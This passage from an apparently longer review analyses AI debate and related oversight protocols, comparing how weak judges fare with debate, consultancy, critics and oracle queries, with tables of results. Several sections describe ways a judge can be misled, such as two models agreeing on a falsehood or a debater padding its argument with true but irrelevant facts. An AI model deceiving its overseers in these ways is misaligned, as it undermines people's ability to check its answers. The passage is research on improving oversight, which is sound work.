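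In the new protocol, disagreement resolution, the consultants are asked to find the truth together. Each consultant reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. The consultant then updates its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. The exchange ends when the two agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and answers the question.

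The table gives average accuracy over both judges and both pairs of consultants. The last column shows how often the more accurate consultant in each pair was right to begin with.

| Question set | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better consultant alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
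| HLE | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% | 62% |
| All | 20% | 57% | 49% | 62% | 65% |

Disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% and debate 49.2%. Disagreement resolution led in 10 of the 12 combinations of question set, judge and consultant pair, and eight of those leads were statistically significant. Debate led in the other two, but neither lead was significant.

Debate appears to pass Valentine's test because it raised accuracy by about 30 points over the unaided judge, but that gain seems to have come from narrowing the options, and the arguments added nothing on average. The unaided judge had to choose from all the options, while a judge who had seen the debate knew the two that strong models had proposed, one of which was always correct. A judge who ignored the arguments and picked one of those two at random would score 50%, slightly more than judges achieved with debate. On HLE, judges who saw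 debates scored well below 50%.

Comparing debate with double consultancy tests the exchange itself more directly, because both methods give the judge arguments for the same two answers. Debate did worse in 8 of the 12 combinations, so on these questions, letting the models respond to each other in order to win was usually worse than having them write separately. Jiang and colleagues suggest that on the hardest questions, following an exchange over several rounds may hurt a weak judge more than it helps.

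They also offer a formal explanation of why cooperation should suit weak judges. In simplified form, and assuming that the judge accepts any answer on which the consultants agree, judge accuracy is roughly

P(both end up with the correct answer) + *q* × P(they still disagree),

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the correct side of a disagreement. Debaters can't change their answers, so they always still disagree, and accuracy is simply *q*. The theory assumes that *q* falls towards one half as the judge gets weaker. In disagreement resolution, the first term can be large even if the judge is hopeless.

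The data fit the part about agreement very closely. Both pairs of consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of their cases. When they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 363 of 365 times with one pair and all 242 times with the other. The data fit the assumption about *q* less well, since judges of debates often scored below one half.

The theory also requires the consultants to be well calibrated, so that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Jiang and colleagues measured this with a squared error, where lower is better. They found errors of about 0.10 when a consultant kept or adopted the correct answer and about 0.50 when it kept or adopted the wrong one, and concluded that calibration was good in the first case and poor in the second. But they converted "high" confidence to 0.75, so a model that always reported high confidence would have similar errors, 0.06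 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The consultants were apparently confident whether they were right or not, so their confidence would have given a judge little guidance.

The judge almost always accepts the answer the consultants agree on, so the accuracy of disagreement resolution nearly equals the share of questions on which they agree on the correct answer. Over all the questions, the better consultant was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so always trusting it would have beaten disagreement resolution by 2.5 points. But a supervisor wouldn't necessarily know which model to trust. The researchers also removed questions until each consultant was right about half the time, so always trusting either one would have scored about 50%. On the remaining questions, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. Neither model's initial accuracy explains the 59%, so the discussions did move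 the consultants towards the correct answer.

The formula also predicts that a better judge gains more from debate than from disagreement resolution, because only debate depends heavily on *q*. To test this, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge for the pair of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and ranked the three judges on each question set by how well they did alone. With the weakest judge, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points on average. With the two stronger judges, it trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The researchers think that stronger judges can extract useful information from a conflict that confuses weaker ones. The evidence for this reversal comes from only one pair of consultants, because the judges barely differed in ability on the other pair's questions.

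All these comparisons assume that the consultants are sincere. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a dishonest model would make debate and disagreement resolution similarly unreliable. But disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable. If two models agree on a falsehood, whether by mistake or on purpose, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement will accept that one too. In a debate, one side must keep arguing for the other answer, so the judge at least hears the objection. However, judges as weak as the ones in these experiments did no better than chance even after hearing it.

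## Mathematics, logic and code

Mathematics, logic and code should suit debate better than most closed questions, because a debater can identify one faulty step, or one input on which a program fails, and the judge can check it without solving the whole problem. This only works if the judge does check it, and does so correctly.

### Correct objections and wrong verdicts

Two of the nine question sets used by Kenton and colleagues have multi-step answers. For GSM8K, the school mathematics set, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 32 short Python programs for each problem. The correct option was a program that returned the official answer, and the wrong option was one that returned a different number, so the wrong options were mistakes a model had actually made.

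Each logic puzzle in PrOntoQA gives statements such as "Fae is a cat" and asks whether a conclusion such as "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The dataset includes a correct chain of reasoning for each puzzle, which the researchers used as the correct option. To make the wrong option, they negated the statements in that chain, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. A judge could in principle reject the wrong chain by finding one line that contradicts the puzzle.

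Debate beat assigned consultancy on both sets, as it did elsewhere in the study. The comparison with direct questioning is less clear. The researchers charted accuracy for each set but tested significance only for all five closed sets together, so their tests can't show whether mathematics or logic differs from the rest. With 128 questions in a set, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

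The researchers read 12 PrOntoQA debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In the twelfth, the honest debater argued badly.

They also read 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, a question set built around common falsehoods, and found only one logical error by the judge. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had picked a reading that suited its answer. Logic puzzles don't have this ambiguity, so wrong verdicts on them are stronger evidence of errors by the judge.

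The researchers read only debates that had gone wrong, so it is unknown how often a correctly identified flaw led to a correct verdict. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so its errors did not come from being weaker than them.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate on harder tasks with newer models. For code, they used 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems with hidden tests. Their logic problems were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A solution counts as correct only if every cell matches.

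In each of five pairings, one model served as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. The critic first recorded whether it agreed with the proposer's solution. Both then wrote speeches in two rounds, without seeing the other's speech from the same round, and neither could change its position.

The critic aimed to assess the solution correctly, not to oppose it, so both models could win or lose. The main baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The researchers also tested an unaided judge, who saw only the problem and the solution, and a short debate, in which the judge saw the solution and the critic's initial assessment but no speeches.

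They scored judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

2*A* / (2*A* + *W* + *R*),

where *A* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, *W* the number of wrong solutions it accepted, and *R* the number of correct solutions it rejected. The F1 score for wrong solutions has the same form, with *A* replaced by the number of wrong solutions the judge rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 scores are 0.89 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. The scores below are in points out of 100.

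| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

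The first three gains are statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers regard as the more reliable estimate. The last two differences are not significant. The samples were large enough to detect gains of about 3 to 5 points, so debate may still have had a smaller benefit in those two cases.

Measured by accuracy, the three gains are about 7, 11 and 11 points. They look larger in macro-F1 because it gives the minority of wrong solutions as much weight as the majority of correct ones.

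Debate also beat the unaided judge in these three pairings. Adding only the critic's initial assessment raised macro-F1 by 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0 points compared with showing the judge the solution alone. Debate can therefore help a judge who already sees everything, which the nine-task study rarely found. The two experiments differ in their models, their tasks and the form of the verdict, and only one of them let the critic agree, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

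### Fewer wrong answers accepted

The next table splits the judges' mistakes into two kinds. Each cell gives the percentage of all verdicts that accepted a wrong solution, then the percentage that rejected a correct one.

| Judge | Unaided | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
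| Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

Where debate beat consultancy, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. About 26% of the solutions by Qwen3.5-122B were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 61% of these after consultancy and 33% after debate. Opus 4.5 accepted about 70% of the wrong solutions after consultancy and 47% after debate.

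When Opus 4.5 judged alone, it rejected many correct solutions. The consultant's explanations almost eliminated that mistake but led the judge to accept more wrong solutions. Adding the critic reversed most of that increase. Compared with judging alone, debate led Opus 4.5 to accept slightly more wrong solutions and reject far fewer correct ones.

The extra computation from running a second model doesn't explain the gains, at least on code. Using two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

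In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. Leaving the speeches out cut the estimated cost of a verdict from $1.55 to $0.76 with the Opus models and from $0.49 to $0.13 with the Gemini models.

This agrees with the earlier finding that extra rounds don't help. But the critic here read the solution before writing, unlike a debater in a simultaneous opening round, so one response to a proposed answer may help even if further replies don't. The researchers say speeches might also be useful in training, but they did not test this.

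### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

They measure the critic's advantage with the critic-judge gap. They treat the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as a verdict, calculate its macro-F1, and subtract the unaided judge's macro-F1. The approximate figures below follow from the error rates they report. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking.

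| Judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Unaided judge's macro-F1 | Critic-judge gap | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86 | 66 | +19 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 74 | +16 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 74 | 62 | +12 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73 | 79 | −6 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74 | 73 | +1 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic had a clear lead and the judge nearly always checked. In the other two, the critic had little or no lead, and the judge checked less often when a critic was present. When these judges saw only the critic's initial assessment, without speeches, they checked in 16% and 25% of cases.

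To get the checking rates, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing a program on an example input. The rates cover only correct verdicts. No person has checked Claude Opus's ratings, and one of the judges belongs to the same model family. The sampling error is about 10 to 13 points, which is small compared with the drop from 82% to 31%.

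The judge may sometimes have had no argument to check. In the one gpt-oss debate that the paper reproduces in full, the critic's initial assessment was the single word "disagree". If this was typical, the 16% for gpt-oss-20B is weak evidence of its tendency to check arguments.

Checking doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. When judges accepted a wrong solution to a logic puzzle, they had nearly always tested the grid only against the proposer's rule. Critics made the same mistake. Each critic was a copy of the proposer, so both may well misread a puzzle in the same way.

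The researchers argue that a critic helps the judge only if it is better than the judge at checking answers. A more familiar explanation for why critics help is the generator-verifier gap, which means that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. All five debaters had this gap, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but giving correct verdicts as critics 76% to 91% of the time. The researchers argue that the gap can't explain why debate helped in only some pairings, because it compares the critic with itself as a solver and not with the judge. For example, gpt-oss-120B was 12 points better at checking than at solving, but its judge was even better at checking.

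The argument is sound, but the data from all five pairings also fit a simpler rule, that debate works when the generator-verifier gap exceeds 14 points. The reported error rates imply gaps of about 16, 28 and 18 points in the three pairings where debate helped, and about 12 and 11 points in the two where it did not.

### A wrong program and a critic who defended it

One of the programming problems gives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. If there is no such tree, the program must print "No". The subtree at the root contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible total is

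*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1.

Qwen3.5-122B wrote a program that rejected a total *s* as too small only if *s* was below *n*. Given *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the program would print "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5.

The unaided judge traced the sample inputs from the problem, found no mistake and accepted the program. After a debate, it rejected it. Elasky and colleagues write in their summary that the critic pointed out the missing bound and the judge then verified it, but the full transcript in their appendix contradicts this.

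In the transcript, the critic agreed with the proposer. It had listed *n* = 2 and *s* = 2 among the inputs that the program handled correctly, although the right output is "No". While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the bound of 2*n* − 1 and realized that the program might fail. But its instructions required it to keep its position, so it argued that the program was correct. The judge traced *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found the error, and ruled against both the proposer and the critic.

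The critic may still have helped by accident. In its next speech, the proposer mentions the input that had been a problem for the critic, so the critic's reasoning had apparently leaked into the debate, where the judge could have seen it. Letting the critic change its position would have been a more reliable way to pass on what it had found.

The paper's other two full transcripts don't match their summaries either. In a logic puzzle presented as a success, the critic again endorsed a wrong solution, and the judge overruled both models. In the example of failure, the researchers say the judge, gpt-oss-20B, ignored a correct objection that the program mishandles the input 0. But the program in the transcript handles that input, and the critic had attacked a different program. The judge was right to dismiss the objection, although the solution failed the hidden tests for another reason.

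The overall scores don't depend on these three debates. The critic in the larger Qwen pairing rejected about 73% of wrong solutions, so its judge often had a real objection to consider. But the three debates aren't evidence that judges improved by checking the critic's claims.

### How well five pairings support the condition

Both parts of the condition, a better critic and a judge who checks, held in three pairings, and neither held in the other two. No pairing met only one part, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary.

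There is some reason to doubt that checking the critic's work caused the judges' improvement. A judge who copied a better critic would also improve, by exactly the difference between the critic's score and the judge's score without the critic. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's output scored within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1, as we would expect if they had copied it. A supervisor could have used the critic's verdicts directly and done about as well without a judge. Checking matters more when the critic might be trying to mislead the judge, and nobody had trained these critics to do that.

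The evidence for the critic's advantage is better. The researchers reran the judging of the larger Qwen pairing's debates, first with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B as judge and then with both judges given simpler instructions. The solutions, critics' assessments and speeches stayed the same.

| Judge | Instructions | Unaided | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
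| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | +1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scores hardly changed and stayed just below the 86 that the critic scored on its own. The gain from debate shrank because the judge's unaided score rose, as the condition predicts. This comparison is a fairer test of the condition than one between pairings that differ in many ways at once.

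The table also shows that about half of the original gain came from instructions that hurt the weaker judge's performance. They told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example, reject a program only if it had a concrete failing input, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The researchers think this made the judge overrule correct solutions, but that can explain only part of the effect. Under the original instructions, the unaided judge wrongly rejected only 4.7% of solutions. Removing all those errors would have raised its macro-F1 to about 71, but the simpler instructions raised it to 74.6, so the judge must also have accepted fewer wrong solutions.

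The judge gpt-oss-20B scored lower under every protocol with simpler instructions, partly because it more often returned verdicts in an unusable format. Debate still gave it no significant gain. The researchers did not repeat the logic experiments with simpler instructions, so debate's gains there might shrink as well.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes the result as a capability threshold that the judge must reach. The code results fit this poorly. Unaided, gpt-oss-20B scored 79 and Qwen3.5-35B scored 66 or 75, depending on the instructions, yet only Qwen gained from debate. The two judges assessed different models' solutions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. But the gap in ability between critic and judge explains the difference more easily than a threshold does, because gpt-oss-20B had no critic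 better than itself to learn from.

The task may also matter, since debate helped in both logic pairings but in only one of the three code pairings. The researchers identified their condition from the same five results it explains, and they call it a hypothesis. They recommend measuring the critic-judge gap on a small sample of tasks before using debate. That sample needs known answers, so a supervisor can't run this test directly on tasks that nobody can check.

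### Right answers for wrong reasons

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments because of problems in pilot debates with the larger Qwen pairing. Only the final answer counted toward the score, and the proposer sometimes reached a correct answer through invalid steps. If a critic exposes such a step and persuades the judge to reject an answer that the benchmark counts as correct, debate scores worse even though the criticism was valid.

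In the pilots, the critic missed flaws in the proposer's solutions. One problem asked for the largest possible value of a ratio, and the proposer assumed without proof that a particular sequence would produce it. The final number was right, and the critic accepted the assumption without testing it. In another problem, about sharing candies among 25 students, the proposer's answer of 300 was wrong. The critic endorsed it and reported that it had verified the arithmetic.

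Models might reach correct answers through nonsensical steps because they remember the answers from training. To test this, Elasky and colleagues collected olympiad problems published within the previous few months. Models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps on these problems, and the researchers conclude that the written reasoning was not how the models found their answers. They don't give rates, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

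The GSM8K questions in the nine-task study have the same weakness in principle, because a program counted as correct if it returned the right number. The researchers suggest marking each part of a solution against a list of criteria instead. A critic could then dispute a single criterion, and the benchmark could be used to check whether the objection was right.

Code benchmarks have a related problem when their tests don't match the task description. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tests and descriptions. One task described a date range as including both its first and last day, which makes ten days from January 1 to January 10, but the test required nine. Both models wrote programs that gave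 ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test.

An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. The researchers corrected the benchmark but ran their main experiments on other tasks, so it remains untested whether the faults caused debate's poor result on the benchmark.

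## Experiments that change only what the judge can see

Debate mostly beat direct questioning when a text was hidden from the judge, but mostly did not when the judge could see everything. These comparisons also involved different kinds of task, such as reading and mathematics, so the hidden text is the obvious explanation but may not be the only one. Isolating its effect would require asking the same questions twice and changing only what the judge can see. Several experiments come close to this.

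### What else differs between a story and a mathematics problem

Two of the nine question sets used by Kenton and colleagues show how much changes along with the hidden text.

| Feature | QuALITY | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Science fiction | School mathematics |
| Material the judge lacks | A long story | None |
| Form of the answers | Short statements | Python programs |
| Origin of the wrong answer | An option that tempted careful readers | A program in which a model had made a mistake |
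| What the judge may know from training | Probably little about the story | A lot of similar mathematics |
| Software check on the debaters' evidence | Yes, for quotations | No |

Any of these differences could affect how much debate helps. For example, debate can't raise a judge's accuracy much on school mathematics problems if the judge already solves most of them alone.

Some of debate's apparent advantage on hidden-passage tasks may come from the software check on evidence, since the closed questions in the nine-task study had no such check. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could otherwise make up a version of the story that fits its answer. They expect other subjects to need their own checks, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

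The judge's instructions differed too. On hidden-passage tasks, they said that the judge had not read the article and that this made its task challenging. On closed questions, the instructions for questioning a consultant still warned the judge not to trust unverified quotes, although there was no text to quote.

The recommended baseline also depends on the task. Khan and colleagues advise comparing debate with consultancy when the judge lacks information, and with the judge's own score when the judge is less capable. Under this advice, a win for debate would mean something different on each kind of task. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by running both comparisons on every task.

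Let *D* be judge accuracy with debate and *Q* judge accuracy with direct questioning. The effect of hiding the text on debate's benefit is

(*D*<sub>hidden</sub> − *Q*<sub>hidden</sub>) − (*D*<sub>visible</sub> − *Q*<sub>visible</sub>),

where the questions, judge and debaters are the same throughout. When the text is visible, *Q* is the score for full-access questioning.

The large QuALITY experiments measured three of these four numbers. They did not measure *D*<sub>visible</sub>, because the judges received either the whole story or a debate about it, but not both. Parrish and colleagues came closest to measuring it, but their judges had only minutes to look at the story.

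### Science questions with and without an expert's explanation

Kenton and colleagues built a pair of tasks from GPQA's graduate-level science questions to allow a direct comparison. In the closed version, neither the judge nor the debaters see the expert's explanation of the correct answer. In the other, GPQA-extractive, the debaters can quote from the explanation, and the judge sees only what they quote.

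Under direct questioning, the judge sees only the question and two options in both versions of GPQA, so its accuracy should be the same apart from chance. If debate beats direct questioning by more on one version than on the other, the judge's skill without debate can't be the reason. By contrast, when debate beats direct questioning on stories but not on mathematics, the reason may be that the judge is better at mathematics on its own.

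The experiment's weakness is that it changes what the debaters see, not what the judge sees at the start. The explanation makes the debaters more capable, because they no longer have to solve a graduate-level problem themselves. The researchers acknowledge that providing it makes the task much simpler.

It also helps one debater more than the other. The honest debater can quote an expert who agrees with it, but the dishonest debater has to find support in a text written to justify the opposite answer. A judge could do well just by favouring the side whose quotations fit its argument better. Most stories don't favour one side, because they weren't written to answer the question. The extractive version also adds the software check and the instructions that go with it.

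The published results are also largely inconclusive. The significance tests pool one version with QuALITY and BoolQ and the other with four closed sets. With 128 questions per version and scores around 70%, the difference between two debate scores has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Even a large difference would show only that debaters with an expert's explanation and a quotation check can pass on what the expert wrote, not which of these factors mattered most.

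Giving the debaters the explanation both times and varying only whether the judge sees it wouldn't fix the GPQA comparison, because a judge who reads the explanation has the answer and doesn't need a debate. Kenton and colleagues chose their image questions from 2,035 that come with explanations so that someone could later build a similar comparison, but it would have the same problem.

### Articles the judge may not need

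BoolQ has the opposite problem, because the judge may not need the hidden article. Kenton and colleagues reproduce a debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quote the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One concludes that the two are separate, while the other argues that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct and that they are therefore the same. The judge can answer without seeing the article, either from some knowledge of anatomy or from the decisive sentence, which both debaters quote.

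A question is effectively closed for a judge that already knows the answer. If debate helps by supplying missing information, it should help mainly on questions the judge can't answer from memory. The researchers report that BoolQ showed many of the same overall patterns as their other tests, but they didn't separate its questions by whether the judge could answer them from memory.

Researchers who divide questions this way need one set of the judge's unaided attempts to sort the questions and another to measure its accuracy. If they use the same attempts for both, the judge's unaided score on the questions it got wrong is zero by definition, and debate would seem to help even if the judge ignored it and guessed.

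Michael and colleagues used fiction, which rules out prior knowledge for people who haven't read it. A language model may have seen a published story in training, so a newly invented text is safer.

### Showing judges the source, without a debate

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied only what the judge saw, using seven public benchmarks. The judges were language models that looked for errors in other models' output. The study had no debaters or consultants, so its results show how much access to a source matters but not whether debate can replace that access.

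On one benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, three judges decided whether a source document supported each claim. The most expensive judge cost at least 10 times as much as the cheapest. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flagged and the share of supported claims it accepted. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy across the three judges |
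|---|---:|
| Claim only | 56.5% to 58.7% |
| Claim and source | 77.5% to 79.5% |

Showing a judge the source added about 20 points, while the choice of judge made a difference of about 2.

An example from another of their benchmarks shows why a better judge can't make up for a missing source. A user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The assistant had retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information. A judge who saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

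These results don't show that access always matters more than capability. The task was to compare a text with its source, which is nearly impossible without the source and fairly easy with it. A judge might see every line of a difficult proof and still need much more capability to check it. Price is also only a rough measure of a judge's capability.

When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the most relevant 11% of a source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. This fits the idea that a few well-chosen quotations in a debate can largely substitute for a text the judge can't see. But the researchers selected the passages closest to the claims being checked, and nobody was trying to mislead the judge.

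They also gave the judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length. False alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The benefit therefore came from the source's content, not from having more to read. Debate experiments rarely include a control like this, even though a transcript also gives the judge more to read.

### Judges who could check facts about an invented world

A small experiment published online in 2026 varied the judge's access to facts during debates. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, with their politics, history and unresolved problems. Answering each of the 106 questions about the continents required combining several facts. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

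Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Neither judge saw the description, but both could send a limited number of factual queries to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had the description. The judge asked whether the description supported a particular claim from the debate, and the oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

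The experimenter ran three debates per question and gave the judges the same transcripts with different numbers of queries. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure for up to five queries comes from 318 debates, but the figure for 20 queries comes from only 39.

| Judge | 0 queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
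| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not run |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five queries than with none. For the larger judge, two queries raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 30. This increase is probably not due to chance, even if the three debates on each question count as one observation. The smaller judge's increase, from 59 to 83, is less certain by the same standard. The perfect score with 20 queries means little, since a judge with a true error rate of 5.3% would have about a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates.

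The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main kinds of failure.

- **A wrong or misleading answer from the oracle.** The judge asked about a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and the oracle rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention any dispute either way. The oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed". About 60% of the larger judge's new errors were of this kind.
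- **A true but irrelevant fact.** The judge asked about a true statement by the dishonest debater that didn't bear on the question. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this debater was right. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors were of this kind.

A better oracle would prevent many errors of the first kind, so we can learn little about debate itself from them. The second kind is more worrying because the judge errs even though every answer it receives is accurate. A debater could exploit this by filling its argument with true but irrelevant facts. Verified quotations carry a similar risk.

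The experiment also varied judge capability independently of the number of queries. Without queries, the smaller judge was wrong 16.7 percentage points more often than the larger one. Adding queries changed the error rate by at most 7.5 points. In this experiment, unlike the one by Kumar and colleagues, the choice of judge mattered more than what the judge could access. The two results don't conflict, because a few yes-or-no answers from an unreliable oracle give a judge far less information than the text itself.

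Surprisingly, a judge who knew nothing about these worlds was right 98% of the time, and one published exchange suggests why. The question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position relative to its rival. The honest debater pointed out that the country's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output and that the rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater conceded the output figure but called it misleading, and called the lost revenue a temporary setback. The judge could see that both sides agreed on facts that favoured the honest debater.

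In this exchange, the dishonest debater mostly reinterpreted real facts, although Khan and colleagues had expected dishonest debaters to make up facts when no software checked their quotations. Nobody had trained these models to win debates, and a debater that was better at inventing a consistent story might have fooled the judge more often.

The test did not compare debate with direct questioning, consultancy or full-access questioning, so it is impossible to tell how much the debates helped. The correct answer to the blockade question gave specific figures and the wrong one did not, so a judge who saw only the two answers might have preferred the correct one anyway.

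### One question set, with access and capability varied separately

A better experiment would use one set of questions and independently vary whether the judge sees the text and how capable the judge is compared with the debaters. There is some evidence that each changes the effect of the other. Khan and colleagues hid the story from judges of different capability, showed them identical transcripts, and found that debate's advantage over other protocols grew with the judge's capability. On the closed questions in the nine-task study, the most capable judge did worse with debate than alone. The two studies used different questions and models, so they can't show whether the judge's access to the text caused the difference.

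The texts should be new, so that no model has seen them in training. They should also be short, because a weak judge that could follow the reasoning might still be unable to process a long text. Kenton and colleagues found that their weakest judge failed to give usable answers on some tasks when worked examples made the instructions longer, and they suspected that the length was the cause.

The questions must also be hard for someone who has read the text. Otherwise a judge with full access would answer nearly all of them correctly, and debate could add little. The text could be an invented tax code, for example, with complicated cases to decide. A weak judge that can read the code might still get a third of the cases wrong, while the debaters would get nearly all of them right.

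The debaters would always have the text, and software would always check their quotations. Researchers could use at least three judges, one as capable as the debaters and two weaker. Carro and colleagues also varied the capability gap by changing only the judge. Each judge would answer with and without the text under each of three methods: direct questioning, assigned consultancy and debate. With three judges, this makes 18 conditions.

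All judges should see the same debate transcripts, so that the quality of the debates can't explain a difference between the judges. But a debater that knew the judge could read the text might argue differently, since it would gain less by leaving out an inconvenient line. The researchers could therefore run a second set of debates in which the debaters know what the judge can see.

If debate only conveys the contents of the text, its advantage over direct questioning should disappear for every judge who can see the text. If it also helps judges reason, weaker judges should still gain from it. There is some reason to expect this, because Elasky and colleagues found gains with nothing hidden from the judge when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers. Debates might also distract or mislead weak judges, who would then do worse with debate than alone, even with the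 text in front of them.

This experiment would need far more questions than most of the experiments described so far. Suppose that judges answer about 70% of questions correctly on average and that hiding the text changes debate's benefit by 10 percentage points. Researchers would need roughly 660 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that change, if results in the different conditions were independent. Using the same questions in every condition would probably lower that number. With only 128 questions, the change would have to be about 23 points for researchers to have the same chance of detecting it.

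## Judges who do worse with AI help than alone

In the nine-task study, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost accuracy when they judged debates on closed questions, and in the experiment on invented continents, a few fact-checking queries made judges worse. Averages like these don't show how help does harm. Researchers can learn more by recording each judge's answer before and after the help, then counting how many right answers the judge gives up and how many wrong ones it corrects. Three recent studies did this with people, and one of them also did it with models.

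In the human studies, debate never lowered judges' average accuracy, but advice from a single model sometimes did. When the judges were models, debate made some more accurate and others much less accurate.

### People who judged debates and consultancies

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and organ bioprinting. Each topic has a true and a false general belief, for example that engineers have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. Each question offers two specific statements, one in line with each belief. In one question, the judge has to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or paid for exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable.

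Judges first stated their general belief, then picked a specific statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended an assigned statement, and then they answered again. The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, but the main comparison uses only 172 of them.

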